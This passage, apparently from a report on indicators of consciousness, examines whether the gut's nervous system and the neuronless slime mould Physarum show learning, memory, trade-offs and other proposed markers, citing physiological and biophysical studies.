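Grau and Joynes think that several more demanding kinds of learning are probably beyond an isolated spinal cord. One is trace conditioning, the proposed indicator that involves learning across a delay. Another is sensory preconditioning, where an animal links two neutral signals and later, when one of them comes to predict a shock, reacts to the other as well. A third is learning to respond to either of two signals but not to both together, which requires the animal to treat the combination as something new. Ginsburg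 and Jablonka's unlimited associative learning requires abilities of this type, and the experiments on spinal rats give no reason to think that a system cut off from the brain can have them. These experiments also never offered the animal a reward for accepting a shock, so they could not show whether an isolated cord can weigh harm against benefit, as researchers have tried to show for fish and crabs.

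## The enteric nervous system

The enteric nervous system, the network of neurons in the gut wall, runs digestion largely by itself in a healthy animal, so researchers can see what it does without the brain's direction and don't have to injure the animal. A spinal cord, by contrast, is isolated from the brain only by injury, and some of its abilities may date from when it was connected. Writers often call the enteric nervous system a "second brain". Michael Schemann, a physiologist in Munich who studies it, calls it a "little brain in the gut" but insists on the quotation marks, according to his university's research magazine, Faszination Forschung (2020).

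### The network in the gut wall

The enteric nervous system extends from the oesophagus to the anus, with branches to the liver, gall bladder and pancreas. Its neurons sit in thousands of small clusters called ganglia, which nerve fibres connect into two layers. The myenteric plexus lies between the gut's lengthwise and circular muscles and controls their movement. The submucosal plexus lies under the gut's lining and mainly controls secretion and absorption.

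Both layers contain sensory neurons, interneurons that pass signals along, and motor neurons that act on the muscle or the lining. Motor neurons can signal gut muscle to relax as well as to contract, whereas a leg muscle receives only signals to contract and relaxes when they stop. Much of what the gut can do depends on the inhibitory motor neurons, which send the signals to relax.

Physiologists had long suspected that the gut had its own sensory neurons, but Spencer and Hu (2020), in *Enteric nervous system*, date the first compelling evidence to the mid-1990s. The best-known type, the Dogiel type II neuron, is a large cell with several long branches, some of them reaching into the gut lining. It responds to chemicals and stretch. Some interneurons also respond directly to stretch, so a single cell can both detect a stimulus and relay signals from its neighbours.

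### The peristaltic reflex

Peristalsis is the travelling contraction that pushes food along the gut. Annahazi and Schemann (2020) describe the reflex that produces it in *The enteric nervous system*.

1. A lump of food stretches the gut wall or acts on it chemically, and sensory neurons in the wall begin to fire.
2. Activity builds up in a network of sensory neurons and interneurons, which excites motor neurons in both directions along the gut.
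3. Above the food, on the side nearer the mouth, excitatory motor neurons release acetylcholine and the muscle contracts.
4. Below the food, inhibitory motor neurons release nitric oxide and other relaxing substances, and the muscle loosens.
5. The food moves into the loosened part and stretches the wall there. Interneurons running down the gut have already made the next circuit more sensitive, so the reflex repeats.

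The motor neurons' fibres are only about a centimetre long, so moving food farther than that takes a chain of these reflexes. When digestion needs more time, the interneurons stop passing on the activation and the contractions stay in one place.

Albrecht von Haller reported in 1755 that intestines removed from the body continue peristalsis. In 1899 the English physiologists William Bayliss and Ernest Starling cut the connections between a dog's intestine and its central nervous system. Stimulating one spot still caused contraction above it and relaxation below it, which they called the "law of the intestine". During the First World War, Paul Trendelenburg observed isolated segments of intestine propelling their contents and introduced the term "peristaltic reflex". Researchers have since recorded nerve-driven movements in isolated pieces of human small intestine and colon.

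An isolated gut can move without signals from neurons because it has pacemaker cells, which make its muscle contract rhythmically, much as the heart's pacemaker does. In *Enteric Neuronal Substrates Underlying Spontaneous and Evoked Neurogenic Contractions in Mouse Colon*, one class of small movements continued at about ten a minute after researchers applied tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks nerve impulses. Propulsion, however, depends on neurons. Spencer and Hu note that mice without the main pacemaker cells of the small intestine live a full life, while mice that never develop enteric neurons die soon after birth. Babies with Hirschsprung's disease lack ganglia in part of the colon. That part stays clenched and blocks the bowel, even though nerves from outside the gut still reach it, and surgeons usually have to remove it.

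Spencer, Hibberd and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of a rhythmic firing pattern in the enteric nervous system*, imaged large populations of neurons in the mouse colon while recording from the muscle beside them. The neurons were active between contractions, but as a contraction began, excitatory and inhibitory neurons in many ganglia started firing together about twice a second. This firing came before the electrical changes in the muscle, so the neurons were driving the muscle's rhythm.

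*Long range synchronization within the enteric nervous system underlies propulsion* (Spencer, Travis and colleagues, 2021), from the same laboratory, measured how far this coordination extends. The researchers removed the colon from mice, ran fluid into the upper end and recorded electrical activity in the muscle at two points up to 30 millimetres apart. The bursts at the two points were synchronized well before the contraction reached the lower one. Moving fluid might have imposed the rhythm, so the researchers replaced it with a metal rod that stretched the colon and could not be expelled. They also paralysed the muscle with a drug. The bursts were still synchronized, even at 50 millimetres. With tetrodotoxin, propulsion stopped and the remaining activity was coordinated over only a few millimetres.

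Neurons excite the muscle along the whole colon at once, but the whole colon does not contract at once. The researchers found that this is because inhibitory neurons fire at the same time and hold back the muscle ahead of the food. When they blocked the production of nitric oxide, the delay between the upper and lower colon disappeared. They estimate that the mouse colon has about 30,000 myenteric neurons and suggest that most or all of them take part.

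Some neuroscientists have proposed synchronised firing between distant parts of the brain as a sign of consciousness. Thousands of neurons in the colon can also synchronise over several centimetres, though at a much slower rhythm, to make the colon contract. If the gut is not conscious, long-range synchrony alone gives a false positive for consciousness.

### How the gut responds to harm

Von Haller also touched isolated intestines with a knife and with corrosive substances, and wrote that they reacted as if still connected to the brain and spinal cord. This reaction counts as nociception in the broad sense. But enteric sensory neurons also respond to ordinary stretch, acidity, sugars and fatty acids, so the reaction to a corrosive could be an unusually strong version of the reaction to a meal, with no neurons specialised for injury involved.

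In isolated pieces of guinea-pig small intestine, cholera toxin strengthened the contractions that propel food and suppressed the mixing movements that nutrients normally cause. In a living animal, it also makes the lining secrete large amounts of water, which causes diarrhoea. Together, these effects look like a good way to get rid of a poison.

However, cholera toxin stimulates the neurons that control secretion, and the result may be a disturbance that the toxin imposes rather than the circuit's defence against it. The toxin's effects also vary in ways that would be odd for an alarm. According to Spencer and Hu, when researchers infused it into the colons of mice, it inhibited the large travelling contractions in females at one stage of the reproductive cycle, but not in males or in females at another stage.

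The gut's reactions to harm are also less flexible than those of Pflüger's headless frog, which switched to wiping with its other foot after losing the first. The gut contracts, relaxes and secretes in response to food as well. These reactions are weak evidence of pain, even for someone who thinks the frog's wiping is strong evidence.

### Evidence that the gut learns

Schemann, Frieling and Enck (2020) reviewed the evidence for learning in *To learn, to remember, to forget* and concluded, "Yes, the gut is smart." They meant implicit learning, in which experience changes a response without conscious recall. Enck summarised the review in Gut Microbiota for Health's *Is there evidence that supports learning and memory in the gut* and added that there is no evidence of explicit learning. In a more cautious article the same year, Schemann and Annahazi wrote that the gut shows electrical and molecular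 stand-ins for habituation, facilitation and conditioned learning, but that strict proof or disproof is still missing.

The evidence for sensitisation, a growing response to repeated stimulation, is the most detailed. In *Memory in the enteric nervous system*, Furness, Clerc and Kunze describe experiments on sensory neurons from the guinea pig's small intestine. They stimulated the neurons' inputs once a second for between one and thirty minutes. Before this, a half-second pulse of current made a neuron fire at most three times. Afterwards the same pulse made it fire more, and the neurons stayed more excitable for up to three and a half hours. Successive bouts of stimulation raised their excitability further.

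Furness and colleagues compare this change with long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of connections that many neuroscientists think underlies memory in the brain. The chemistry supports the comparison, since both probably depend on enzymes that modify proteins in the cell. But the gut neuron retains very little information, only that its inputs have recently been active, which could be useful during a long meal.

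Whole reflexes change too. Peter Holzer studied isolated intestine whose reflex to stretching had been weakened by drugs. Stretching the intestine for five seconds every two minutes strengthened the reflex again within 10 to 20 minutes. Other changes last longer but have more complicated causes. Enck reports that inflammation caused by chemicals, or stress from outside the gut, can disturb the gut's movements long afterwards, even in isolated segments.

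| Finding | Where researchers observed it | Role of the brain and spinal cord |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory neurons stay excitable for hours | Guinea-pig gut tissue | None |
| Repeated stretching strengthens a reflex | Isolated intestine | None |
| Disturbed movement outlasts inflammation or stress | Living animals, then isolated segments | Possibly needed to produce the change, but not to maintain it |
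| Repeated stretching raises blood pressure more | Living rats | Needed |
| Repeated stretching causes more discomfort | Human volunteers | Needed |

The disturbance after stress resembles the stretch reflex that researchers trained in intact animals, which persisted after they cut the spinal cord. In both cases, tissue retains a change that the brain may have helped to cause. Inflammation can also injure tissue, so a lasting change after it may be damage, like a scar, which few people would call a memory.

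Enck lists dishabituation, the return of a habituated response after a new stimulus, among the processes that apply to the gut. If dishabituation occurs in whole reflexes as well as in single connections, the gut habituates in the ordinary sense.

The case for associative learning is weaker. Enck infers from the stronger response of gut reflexes to a repeated stimulus that they can be conditioned, though he allows that more sensitive detectors might explain it. A stronger response to one repeated stimulus is sensitisation. A Pavlovian experiment would also need a second event that the first one predicts. Even then, the result might be explained without an association, as with Grau and Joynes's spinal rats. People who treat associative learning as an indicator of consciousness therefore have little reason, so far, to think the gut shows it.

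Researchers also disagree about how quickly the gut replaces its neurons, which affects how it could store anything for long. In 2017 Kulkarni and colleagues proposed that the mouse's small intestine replaces its myenteric neurons so fast that more than 85% are under two weeks old. Spencer and Hu doubt this, partly because tracing dyes remain visible in neurons for many days. They also find it hard to see how connections between neurons could survive such turnover. If Kulkarni's group is right, a memory lasting months would have to survive the replacement of nearly every cell that first held it.

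### The number of neurons

People often treat a large number of neurons as a rough sign of a capable mind, since more neurons allow more complicated processing. The gut is an awkward case for this indicator. Muehlhauser listed 400 million neurons for the human enteric nervous system in his table, but elsewhere in the same report he wrote that it has about five times as many neurons as a rat's brain. These figures are inconsistent, since a rat's brain has about 200 million neurons and five times that is a billion.

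Other published figures vary almost as much. Annahazi and Schemann give 200 to 600 million neurons for mammals, *The Enteric Nervous System and Its Emerging Role as a Therapeutic Target* gives 400 to 600 million for humans, and *Rewiring the Brain Through the Gut* gives about 200 million. Michel, Kuch and colleagues (2022) thought such figures were more often anecdotal than based on counts. For *How big is the little brain in the gut?*, they stained the neurons in samples from the whole digestive tract of three species, calculated the average density in each layer and combined the densities with the size of the gut.

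| Species | Myenteric neurons per cm² | Submucosal neurons per cm² | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 35,011 | 16,685 | 2.6 million |
| Guinea pig | 24,315 | 11,850 | 14.6 million |
| Human | 21,698 | 16,367 | 168 million |

The human total of 168 million neurons is the best current estimate, but it is less certain than the other two because the researchers took the dimensions of the human gut from earlier publications and the neuron densities varied considerably from place to place. By this estimate, the human gut has somewhat fewer neurons than a rat's brain and about as many as the human spinal cord. Stanford Medicine's *The gut's 'second brain'* still says the gut has many more neurons than the spinal cord.

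The number of neurons is a poor indicator of consciousness by itself. A person's gut has about 65 times as many neurons as a mouse's because it is much larger, even though its neurons are less densely packed. The extra neurons seem mostly to serve the additional gut wall, using similar circuits. Mice that lose at least half of their enteric neurons can still produce the colon's rhythmic contractions and live a normal lifespan, which suggests a lot of duplication.

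A honeybee's brain has roughly a million neurons, less than a hundredth of the human gut's total, yet researchers take the possibility of consciousness much more seriously in bees than in the gut because of what bees can learn and how their brains combine information. Neuron number plausibly matters only in a system with the right organisation. If so, the organisation provides most of the evidence, and the number at best gives some indication of how much the system can do with that organisation.

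### Transmitters, feedback and autonomy

The gut's chemistry also resembles the brain's. *Long-Term Implicit Epigenetic Stress Information in the Enteric Nervous System* reports more than 30 neurotransmitters in the gut, including serotonin and dopamine. Enteric neurons also release enkephalins, which are among the body's own opioids. Researchers often count a natural opioid system as evidence that an animal can feel pain. But enkephalins in the gut slow movement and reduce secretion, so the presence of opioids is not enough evidence of pain. It matters more whether they change how the animal responds to injury, though even the severed spinal cord passes some versions of that test.

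The enteric nervous system is less like the brain and spinal cord than their shared signalling chemicals suggest. Spencer and Hu note that most of the signalling chemicals found in enteric neurons have not been shown to work as transmitters there. For example, there is only weak evidence that glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, is a transmitter in the gut. Glycine, which usually inhibits neurons in the spinal cord, excites neurons in the gut.

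It is easy to misjudge what a familiar chemical such as serotonin does. Work in Edith Bülbring's laboratory in the 1950s suggested that serotonin from the gut's lining triggers peristalsis. Much later, when researchers blocked serotonin production in the gut lining of mice, food still moved through at the normal speed. When others removed the lining altogether, the colon still propelled pellets. The contraction turned out to cause the serotonin release that accompanied it.

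The gut and the brain may have inherited their shared chemistry. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, has a net of neurons around its gut and no brain. Annahazi and Schemann infer that brains evolved from a nervous system like the gut's. If so, the two would probably share many transmitters whether or not both support experience.

Recurrent processing theory holds that perception becomes conscious when signals return from later stages of processing to earlier ones, so feedback loops look like an indicator of consciousness. The gut has loops at several levels. Its sensory neurons excite one another, and interneurons running up the gut connect with those running down it. *Multiple Neural Oscillators and Muscle Feedback* combined recordings from guinea-pig intestine with a computer model and concluded that the muscle is also part of the circuit, since its contractions feed back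 to the neurons and help to time the next burst. A supporter of the theory can object that the loops it describes refine a perception, for example by separating a figure from its background, whereas the gut's loops set the rhythm of a movement. That objection is reasonable, but it implies that finding a loop in the anatomy is not enough to show that the indicator is present.

The gut's autonomy may be the main reason people call its nervous system a second brain. Cutting the vagus nerve or the sympathetic nerves hardly affects peristalsis, according to VIVO Pathophysiology's *Physiology of Peristalsis*, and Annahazi and Schemann think the brain at most modulates the gut's vital functions. The gut also sends out control signals. *The enteric nervous system and neurogastroenterology* (Furness, 2012) describes enteric neurons that extend to the pancreas, the gall bladder, the spinal cord and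 the brain stem. In *A Novel Mode of Sympathetic Reflex Activation*, Hibberd, Yew and colleagues (2020) studied neurons that carry signals from the colon to nerve clusters outside it, which can then reduce activity in other parts of the gut.

But independence from the brain is common in the body. A heart, for example, keeps beating after a surgeon removes it. The gut's independence would be better evidence of a mind if the gut set its own goals or found new ways to reach them, but it mostly runs a fixed set of programs without the brain's control.

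### What the gut seems to lack

The gut's neurons respond to what fills the gut, touches it or reaches it through the blood. They can detect a wide range of stimuli, including temperature, tastes and smells, but only when these reach the gut. By contrast, an animal that keeps track of its surroundings can approach food it has not yet touched or avoid a place where it was hurt. None of the gut's known reflexes requires a model of anything outside the gut.

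The gut's choices are similarly narrow. It propels, mixes or stores its contents depending on what they are, much as an automatic gearbox selects a gear, though this can look like a decision. In the isolated small intestine, fatty acid brings on mixing, while cholera toxin favours propulsion. The spinal cord is a little more flexible, since Grau's rats learned to hold up a leg because of what happened when it dropped. A piece of gut that learned a new pattern of contraction from its consequences would be much better evidence of flexible choice than the reflexes are.

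The gut also has no obvious place where its information comes together. Its ganglia form a long chain, and the colon's neurons can share a rhythm, but a shared rhythm alone is not a global workspace. After surgeons remove a diseased length of bowel, the rest continues to digest food.

The gut's reflexes are better established than its apparent lack of planning or choice. Physiologists study the gut to understand digestion and disease, and have had little reason to test it for either ability. Still, a system with so few possible actions probably has little use for them.

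### Sensations from the gut

Stomach aches depend on sensory neurons that are separate from the gut's own nervous system and send signals to the brain, so we could feel them even if the gut itself is non-conscious. These neurons have their endings in the gut wall, but their cell bodies lie outside it, near the spinal cord or at the top of the vagus nerve. A swallowed meal can activate both these sensory neurons, whose signals lead to a feeling of fullness, and the gut's own neurons, which move the meal along.

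In the colon, the nerve endings that send signals to the spinal cord fire more when the muscle tightens. The gut's own sensory neurons respond mainly to the muscle's length and hardly at all to changes in its tension. The neurons that carry signals out of the colon to nearby nerve clusters fire less during a contraction. During a painful cramp, the nerves to the brain may therefore be very active while some of the gut's own neurons are less active, so the pain does not reliably indicate what the enteric nervous system is doing.

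The systems do influence each other. People with irritable bowel syndrome feel pain when a balloon stretches the bowel by an amount that other people tolerate, and Furness and colleagues suggest that lasting excitability in the gut's sensory neurons might contribute. That would make the enteric nervous system part of the cause of the pain, but it would not mean that the enteric nervous system feels the pain.

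If a surgeon cuts the nerves between a length of bowel and the brain, the person loses any sensation that those nerves carried, but the bowel keeps pushing food along. This movement, called peristalsis, therefore does not depend on the feelings that people report from their guts. This does not rule out an experience in the gut that the brain cannot report.

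## Slime moulds

The spinal cord and the gut contain neurons, so someone who thinks experience depends on neurons might hesitate to use either as a negative control. *Physarum polycephalum*, a yellow slime mould that lives in damp forest litter, has no neurons. Yet experimenters have reported that it solves mazes, escapes from traps, learns to ignore a harmless repellent and accepts bright light to reach better food. Vallverdú, Castro and colleagues (2017), in *Slime mould*, even credit it with "proto-consciousness".

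Researchers have proposed physical mechanisms for most of these abilities. Words like "memory" and "decision" can still be appropriate, because memory in animals has physical mechanisms too. These words are useful if they help us predict the slime mould's behaviour in new situations, but not if they suggest abilities it turns out to lack while the mechanism correctly predicts where it succeeds and fails.

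### One large cell

For most of its active life, *Physarum* is a plasmodium, a single cell with millions of nuclei. It can cover hundreds of square centimetres and creeps at up to about four centimetres an hour, engulfing bacteria and fungi. If a researcher cuts it up, each piece becomes a complete slime mould within minutes, and genetically identical pieces fuse again when they touch. One cell can therefore supply hundreds of identical subjects for an experiment. The last common ancestor of slime moulds and animals had no nervous system, so *Physarum*'s abilities cannot be left over from one.

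The cell has a fan-shaped front and a network of tubes behind it. The tubes' gel-like walls contain actin and myosin, the proteins that contract our muscles. The walls squeeze rhythmically, driving the fluid inside back and forth in cycles of roughly two minutes. A slight forward bias adds up over many cycles and moves the cell.

Each stretch of wall contracts by itself but also pulls on its neighbours, so their contractions gradually synchronise. Food or moisture makes the nearby wall contract faster and soften, and fluid flows towards it. Light and certain salts stiffen the wall and restrict the flow. A stimulus at one edge can therefore redirect the whole cell without any one part controlling the rest.

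### Mazes and railways

In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues reported in *Nature* that *Physarum* could solve a maze. They spread plasmodium through a small maze, where it formed a single cell filling the passages, with food at two points. The cell withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes until one tube joined the two food sources by the shortest of four possible routes. The researchers called this "a primitive intelligence".

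A rat in a maze has to search for the exit. The plasmodium already occupied every route, so it only had to abandon the worse ones, and the physics of flow goes a long way towards explaining how. The volume of fluid that passes through a tube each second is

$$Q = \frac{\pi R^4}{8\mu L}\,\Delta p$$

where *R* is the tube's radius, *L* its length, μ the thickness (viscosity) of the fluid and Δ*p* the difference in pressure between its ends. With the same pressure difference, a tube half as long carries twice the flow. Tubes that carry more flow widen and the others shrink. Since doubling the radius multiplies the flow by sixteen, a small early advantage soon becomes a large one.

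This explains why the shorter tube gains, but not why the cell should end up with just one tube. Proverbio and Giordano (2025), in *Threshold sensing yields optimal path formation in Physarum polycephalum*, which they revised in February 2026, proved that it will do so in a model that treats the slime mould as an electrical circuit. In the ideal version, tube *k* lets nothing through until the pressure across it reaches a threshold *V<sub>k</sub>*, much as the gel in a real slime mould suddenly breaks down into fluid. If *i<sub>k</sub>* is the flow through the tube, the circuit settles into the pattern that minimises

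$$\sum_k V_k\,|i_k|$$

Suppose the thresholds along one route add up to 3 and those along another to 5. All the flow ends up on the first route because its total is lower. If the tubes instead responded in proportion to pressure, like ordinary resistors of 3 and 5 units, five-eighths of the flow would take the first route and three-eighths the second. A threshold that isn't perfectly sharp gives a result in between, which may be why real slime moulds often keep a few extra branches.

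Equations of the same form had already described electrical discharges such as lightning, which nobody thinks of as solving a problem. "Finding the shortest path" fairly describes the outcome in both cases, but there is no reason to read it as describing a mental process, because nothing in the circuit compares one whole route with another. The proof is limited because it assumes that the slime mould already fills the maze, and because the quantities in the model do not correspond exactly to anything a biologist can measure.

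Chris Reid and Madeleine Beekman tested *Physarum* in a harder maze, based on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, with more than 32,000 routes. It sometimes built a network of minimal length but often built a longer one. When the researchers changed the maze, many plasmodia withdrew completely and grew through it again, and this time they always found a minimal path. The slime they had left behind the first time may have guided them, so the improvement need not reflect insight.

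In the best-known network experiment, from 2010, Atsushi Tero, Nakagaki and colleagues put food on a plate at positions that matched stations in the Tokyo region and let a plasmodium spread outwards from the centre. Over about 26 hours it pruned itself into a network that they found comparable to the real railway on three measures. *Applications to Biological Networks of Adaptive Hagen-Poiseuille Flow on Graphs* (2023) describes these as the network's total length, the average shortest distance between two food sources (efficiency), and fault tolerance, which concerns how likely the loss of a link is to cut off part of the network.

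Engineers and slime moulds face a similar trade-off, since extra links use material but keep the network connected after a break. But all three measures apply to the finished network, so a good score is no evidence of planning. Tero's team also wrote a model in which tubes grow or shrink with the flow through them. They could adjust its settings to produce shorter or more robust networks.

### Memory in tubes and trails

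The tubes that carry fluid can also record where food was. Kramar and Alim (2021), in *Encoding memory in tube diameter hierarchy of living flow network*, placed food beside a foraging plasmodium and photographed it. Within 45 minutes the plasmodium had turned towards the food. After 310 minutes it had eaten nearly all the food and was foraging again, but a ring of thick tubes still surrounded the spot.

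Kramar and Alim measured 2,165 tubes in one slime mould's network as it responded to food. Within about 15 minutes, thick tubes leading towards the food had widened, and some of those near it had doubled in diameter, while thinner and more distant tubes had shrunk. The widening spread at 15 micrometres a second, the speed at which the fluid carries particles. That was too fast for a diffusing chemical and far too slow for a change in pressure. Kramar and Alim concluded that food triggers the release of a substance that softens the tube walls, and that the flow carries it along. Nobody has identified the substance, but the main candidates are calcium and ATP, the cell's energy carrier.

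Once a tube has widened, it carries more fluid, so the cell is more likely to move in that direction later. This meets the ordinary definition of memory, the storage and retrieval of information. Kramar and Alim also compare this process to associative memory because it strengthens existing connections. The comparison is loose, since the slime mould has not learned to associate one event with another.

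The definition also covers things that hardly anyone would call minds. *Memory Formation in Adaptive Networks* (Bhattacharyya, Zwicker and Alim, 2022) shows theoretically how a network whose links adapt to their load, as our blood vessels do, can under some conditions store the position of a past load. Links that vanish do not return, and the gaps preserve the information. So this type of memory, though correctly called memory, is weak evidence of consciousness.

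*Physarum* can also use its surroundings as a memory. It leaves a trail of translucent slime as it moves, and it usually avoids this slime afterwards. In 2012 Reid, Tanya Latty, Audrey Dussutour and Beekman put plasmodia in front of a U-shaped barrier, with sugar diffusing from the far side. The sugar draws the cell into the dead end, and the cell has to move away from the barrier and go round it to reach the food. For some of the plasmodia, the researchers first coated the whole surface with slime, so that a new trail could not be told apart from the rest. These plasmodia were much worse at escaping. When there was no trap, the cells managed without their trails, so the coating had not simply made them poor at moving.

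In 2017 a team that included members of the first group tested plasmodia in more complicated labyrinths. Trails helped in an open field of obstacles and in a labyrinth with two decision points, but not in one with three decision points and long dead ends. A cell that had taken a wrong turn could leave only by going back over its own slime, which it avoided. This failure is what we would expect if the slime mould follows a rule of avoiding slime, whereas calling the trail a memory might suggest that it can use the trail to retrace its steps.

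A plasmodium usually avoids its own slime, but will cross it if the food beyond is concentrated enough. It also avoids places that starving cells of the same strain have explored, but is attracted to places that well-fed ones have explored. The trail therefore contains more information than whether a place has been visited. The philosophers Matthew Sims and Julian Kiverstein count the use of the trail as extended cognition, on much the same principle that Facchin and colleagues apply to the spinal cord. Even on their view, the trail extends a way of finding food, and whether the slime mould experiences anything is a further question.

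### Regular cold spells

*Physarum* slows down in cold, dry air. In 2008 Tetsu Saigusa, Nakagaki and colleagues exposed plasmodia to three short spells of these conditions at regular intervals, for example an hour apart. When the fourth was due, the researchers left the air as it was, and the plasmodia slowed down anyway. If no more spells came, the slowing died away. But even six hours later, a single new spell brought the slowing back at the expected time.

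The slime mould slowed as if it expected the cold. It may time the interval between cold spells with its own internal oscillations, as rats seem to do, but this is untested. Regular spells could bring a set of oscillators into step. The oscillators would stay in step for a while after the spells stopped and then drift apart, which would explain why the slowing fades. The severed spinal cord may do something similar, since regular shocks seem to set off a walking rhythm that continues when shocks are left out.

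Expectation in an animal usually affects more than one response. A dog that expects rain might go indoors as well as tuck in its tail. The plasmodia slowed as they do in the cold, even though it wasn't cold. "Anticipation" accurately describes the timing, but there is no sign yet that the slime mould uses the information for anything besides slowing down. Most of the evidence that slime moulds can anticipate events comes from Saigusa's experiments.

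### Food against light

The slime mould *Physarum* makes trade-offs between benefit and harm, though it has no neurons. Researchers treat such trade-offs as an indicator of sentience because an animal that weighs food against injury seems to need a common scale for the two, and a natural candidate is how good or bad each one feels.

Bright light harms plasmodia. In 2010 Latty and Beekman offered plasmodia a choice between rich food in strong light and poor food in the dark. The plasmodia chose the poor food unless the illuminated food was at least five times as concentrated. Nakagaki and colleagues had already found a similar compromise within a single tube. When a plasmodium joined two food sources across a plate partly in bright light, the tube bent so that more of it lay in the dark, much as a ray of light bends where air meets water. The tube did not bend this way when the whole plate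 was dark or lit, so the bend depended on the contrast between the two areas.

The stiffness of the slime mould's wall could be the common scale on which it compares food with light. Food softens the nearby wall and draws fluid in, while light stiffens it and keeps fluid out. If both act on the same part of the cell, fluid will flow there only when the food has the larger effect. It is unclear whether this accounts for the fivefold figure, but it shows how a trade-off could work without anything feeling good or bad. We can accurately say that the slime mould weighs food against light, but it would be pointless to add that it wants the food or dreads the light. An animal's trade-off is better evidence of sentience if researchers can rule out a similarly direct mechanism.

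Latty and Beekman found in 2011 that choices also depend on what else is available. They adjusted food and light until plasmodia showed no preference between two options, one with richer food and the other with less light. Adding a third, inferior option made the plasmodia favour one of the original two. Economists call this irrational because an option that nobody should choose should not change how the others are ranked. People make the same mistake when shopping. The slime mould also faced a trade-off between speed and accuracy when choices were difficult.

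These results rule out the simplest explanation, that each food source produces a response of fixed strength and the strongest response determines the choice. The slime mould must in some way be comparing options, so the mental description is useful here. But making the same mistake as a conscious animal is poor evidence that the slime mould is conscious too. For example, if competing flows draw on the same limited supply of fluid, a third flow could easily cause the mistake by disturbing the balance between the first two.

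Comparing two food sources may require very little of a slime mould. In a 2016 experiment by Reid and colleagues, a plasmodium sat between two strips dotted with different amounts of food and extended into both before settling on one. This is a version of the "two-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must find out which of two slot machines pays better without wasting too much money on the worse one. The researchers compared ten possible rules with the cells' behaviour. The best match was a moderately complex rule, which was to explore each strip in proportion to the number of rewards already found there. This rule does nearly as well as the mathematically best strategy, and each part of the cell can follow it by growing where it has found food.

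### Habituation to a repellent

The strongest claim that *Physarum* learns comes from Dussutour's laboratory in Toulouse. In *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) had slime moulds cross a 13-millimetre bridge of agar jelly to reach food once a day for nine days. For some, the bridge contained quinine or caffeine, bitter substances that *Physarum* avoids but that are harmless at the concentrations used.

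| Group | Days 1–5 | Day 6 | Days 7–8 | Day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (200 slime moulds) | Plain bridge | Half plain, half quinine or caffeine | Plain | Half plain, half quinine or caffeine |
| Quinine (140) | Quinine | Quinine or caffeine | Plain | Quinine or caffeine |
| Caffeine (70) | Caffeine | Quinine or caffeine | Plain | Quinine or caffeine |

On the first day, control slime moulds took about an hour to enter the bridge and another hour to cross it. Those facing quinine waited two and a half hours and then took four hours to cross, on a very narrow extension of the cell. Those facing caffeine waited almost five hours but then crossed at normal speed. Over the next days both groups entered sooner and spread out more, and the quinine group eventually crossed twice as fast. By the sixth day both groups looked much like the controls on plain agar, though still slightly slower.

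Boisseau and colleagues gave caffeine to slime moulds that had habituated to quinine, to rule out tiredness or blunted senses. These slime moulds avoided caffeine as strongly as untrained ones did, and those habituated to caffeine likewise avoided quinine. After two days on plain bridges, the quinine group had fully recovered its aversion to quinine, and the caffeine group had partly recovered its aversion to caffeine. These results meet the main criteria for habituation. The researchers suspect that the change occurs at the cell's sensors, because habituation to one bitter substance did not spread to the other.

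The laboratory then tested whether habituation could pass between slime moulds. Vogel and Dussutour (2016, *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms*) habituated 2,190 slime moulds to salt over five days and raised as many without it. They let the slime moulds fuse in groups of two to four, in 19 combinations, and timed how long each fused cell took to cross a salty bridge. Every combination with at least one habituated member crossed faster than those with none. Crossing time fell as the proportion of habituated members rose to about 40%, then levelled off at 47% below that of untrained cells.

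Two fused slime moulds are a single cell, so it might be misleading to say that one taught the other. Vogel and Dussutour therefore separated fused pairs with a spatula. The untrained member still avoided salt after one hour of fusion, but after three hours it behaved like its habituated partner. Veins between the two had become visible after about two hours, which suggests that whatever carries the habituation travels in the fluid inside them.

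### What a habituated cell retains

The salt itself was an obvious candidate for the physical basis of the memory. Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019), in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, fed plasmodia salty food for six days and found that they contained about ten times as much sodium as controls. The plasmodia with the most sodium showed the least aversion to salt. After returning to plain food, they expelled most of the sodium as their aversion came back.

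The team also dried slime moulds into their dormant form and revived them a month later. Of the habituated ones, 94 of 100 crossed a salty bridge within a day, compared with 54 of 98 controls. The habituated moulds had kept some of the extra sodium. The researchers also placed drops of salt water on untrained plasmodia and waited two hours for them to absorb it. On salty agar, these plasmodia were as slow as controls to start exploring, but then spread faster.

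Boussard and colleagues call the absorbed repellent a "circulating memory". Salt outside the cell changes the voltage across its membrane, which slows the slime mould down, and they suggest that sodium inside the cell may restore the voltage. If so, salt disturbs the slime mould less because it has become saltier, not because it has found out that salt is harmless. In this case the mechanism undermines the description "learning to ignore", which implies that repeated encounters matter because of what they indicate, since a single soaking produced part of the same effect. In a sea slug, by contrast, habituation weakens connections between neurons, and the nervous system does not have to absorb whatever touched the animal.

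Uptake probably does not fully explain the habituation, since the soaking imitated only part of the training and nobody has shown that the slime moulds store quinine or caffeine. In 2023 *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium* reported that the tubes of quinine-trained cells changed over several days from a branching tree to a mesh. Disrupting or redirecting the network after training seems to have affected the habituation, which should not happen if only the stored chemical mattered.

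A model from August 2026 needs no stored repellent. Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, describe the slime mould as a front and a rear, with the tip moving at a speed of

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = \gamma\,(p_r - p_f)$$

Here ℓ is the position of the tip, *p<sub>r</sub>* and *p<sub>f</sub>* are the fluid pressures at the rear and front, and γ is a constant. Two further equations describe how the pressures change:

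1. Quinine raises the pressure at the front, so the tip slows down.
2. The chemical that controls the pressure spreads backwards, and the rear pressure rises as well.
3. When the quinine is gone, the difference between the two pressures soon returns to normal, but both remain higher than before. The cell therefore crosses a plain bridge at its usual speed.
4. At the next encounter, quinine also speeds up the breakdown of the chemical at the front. More of it is there to break down, so the front pressure rises less and the tip slows less.

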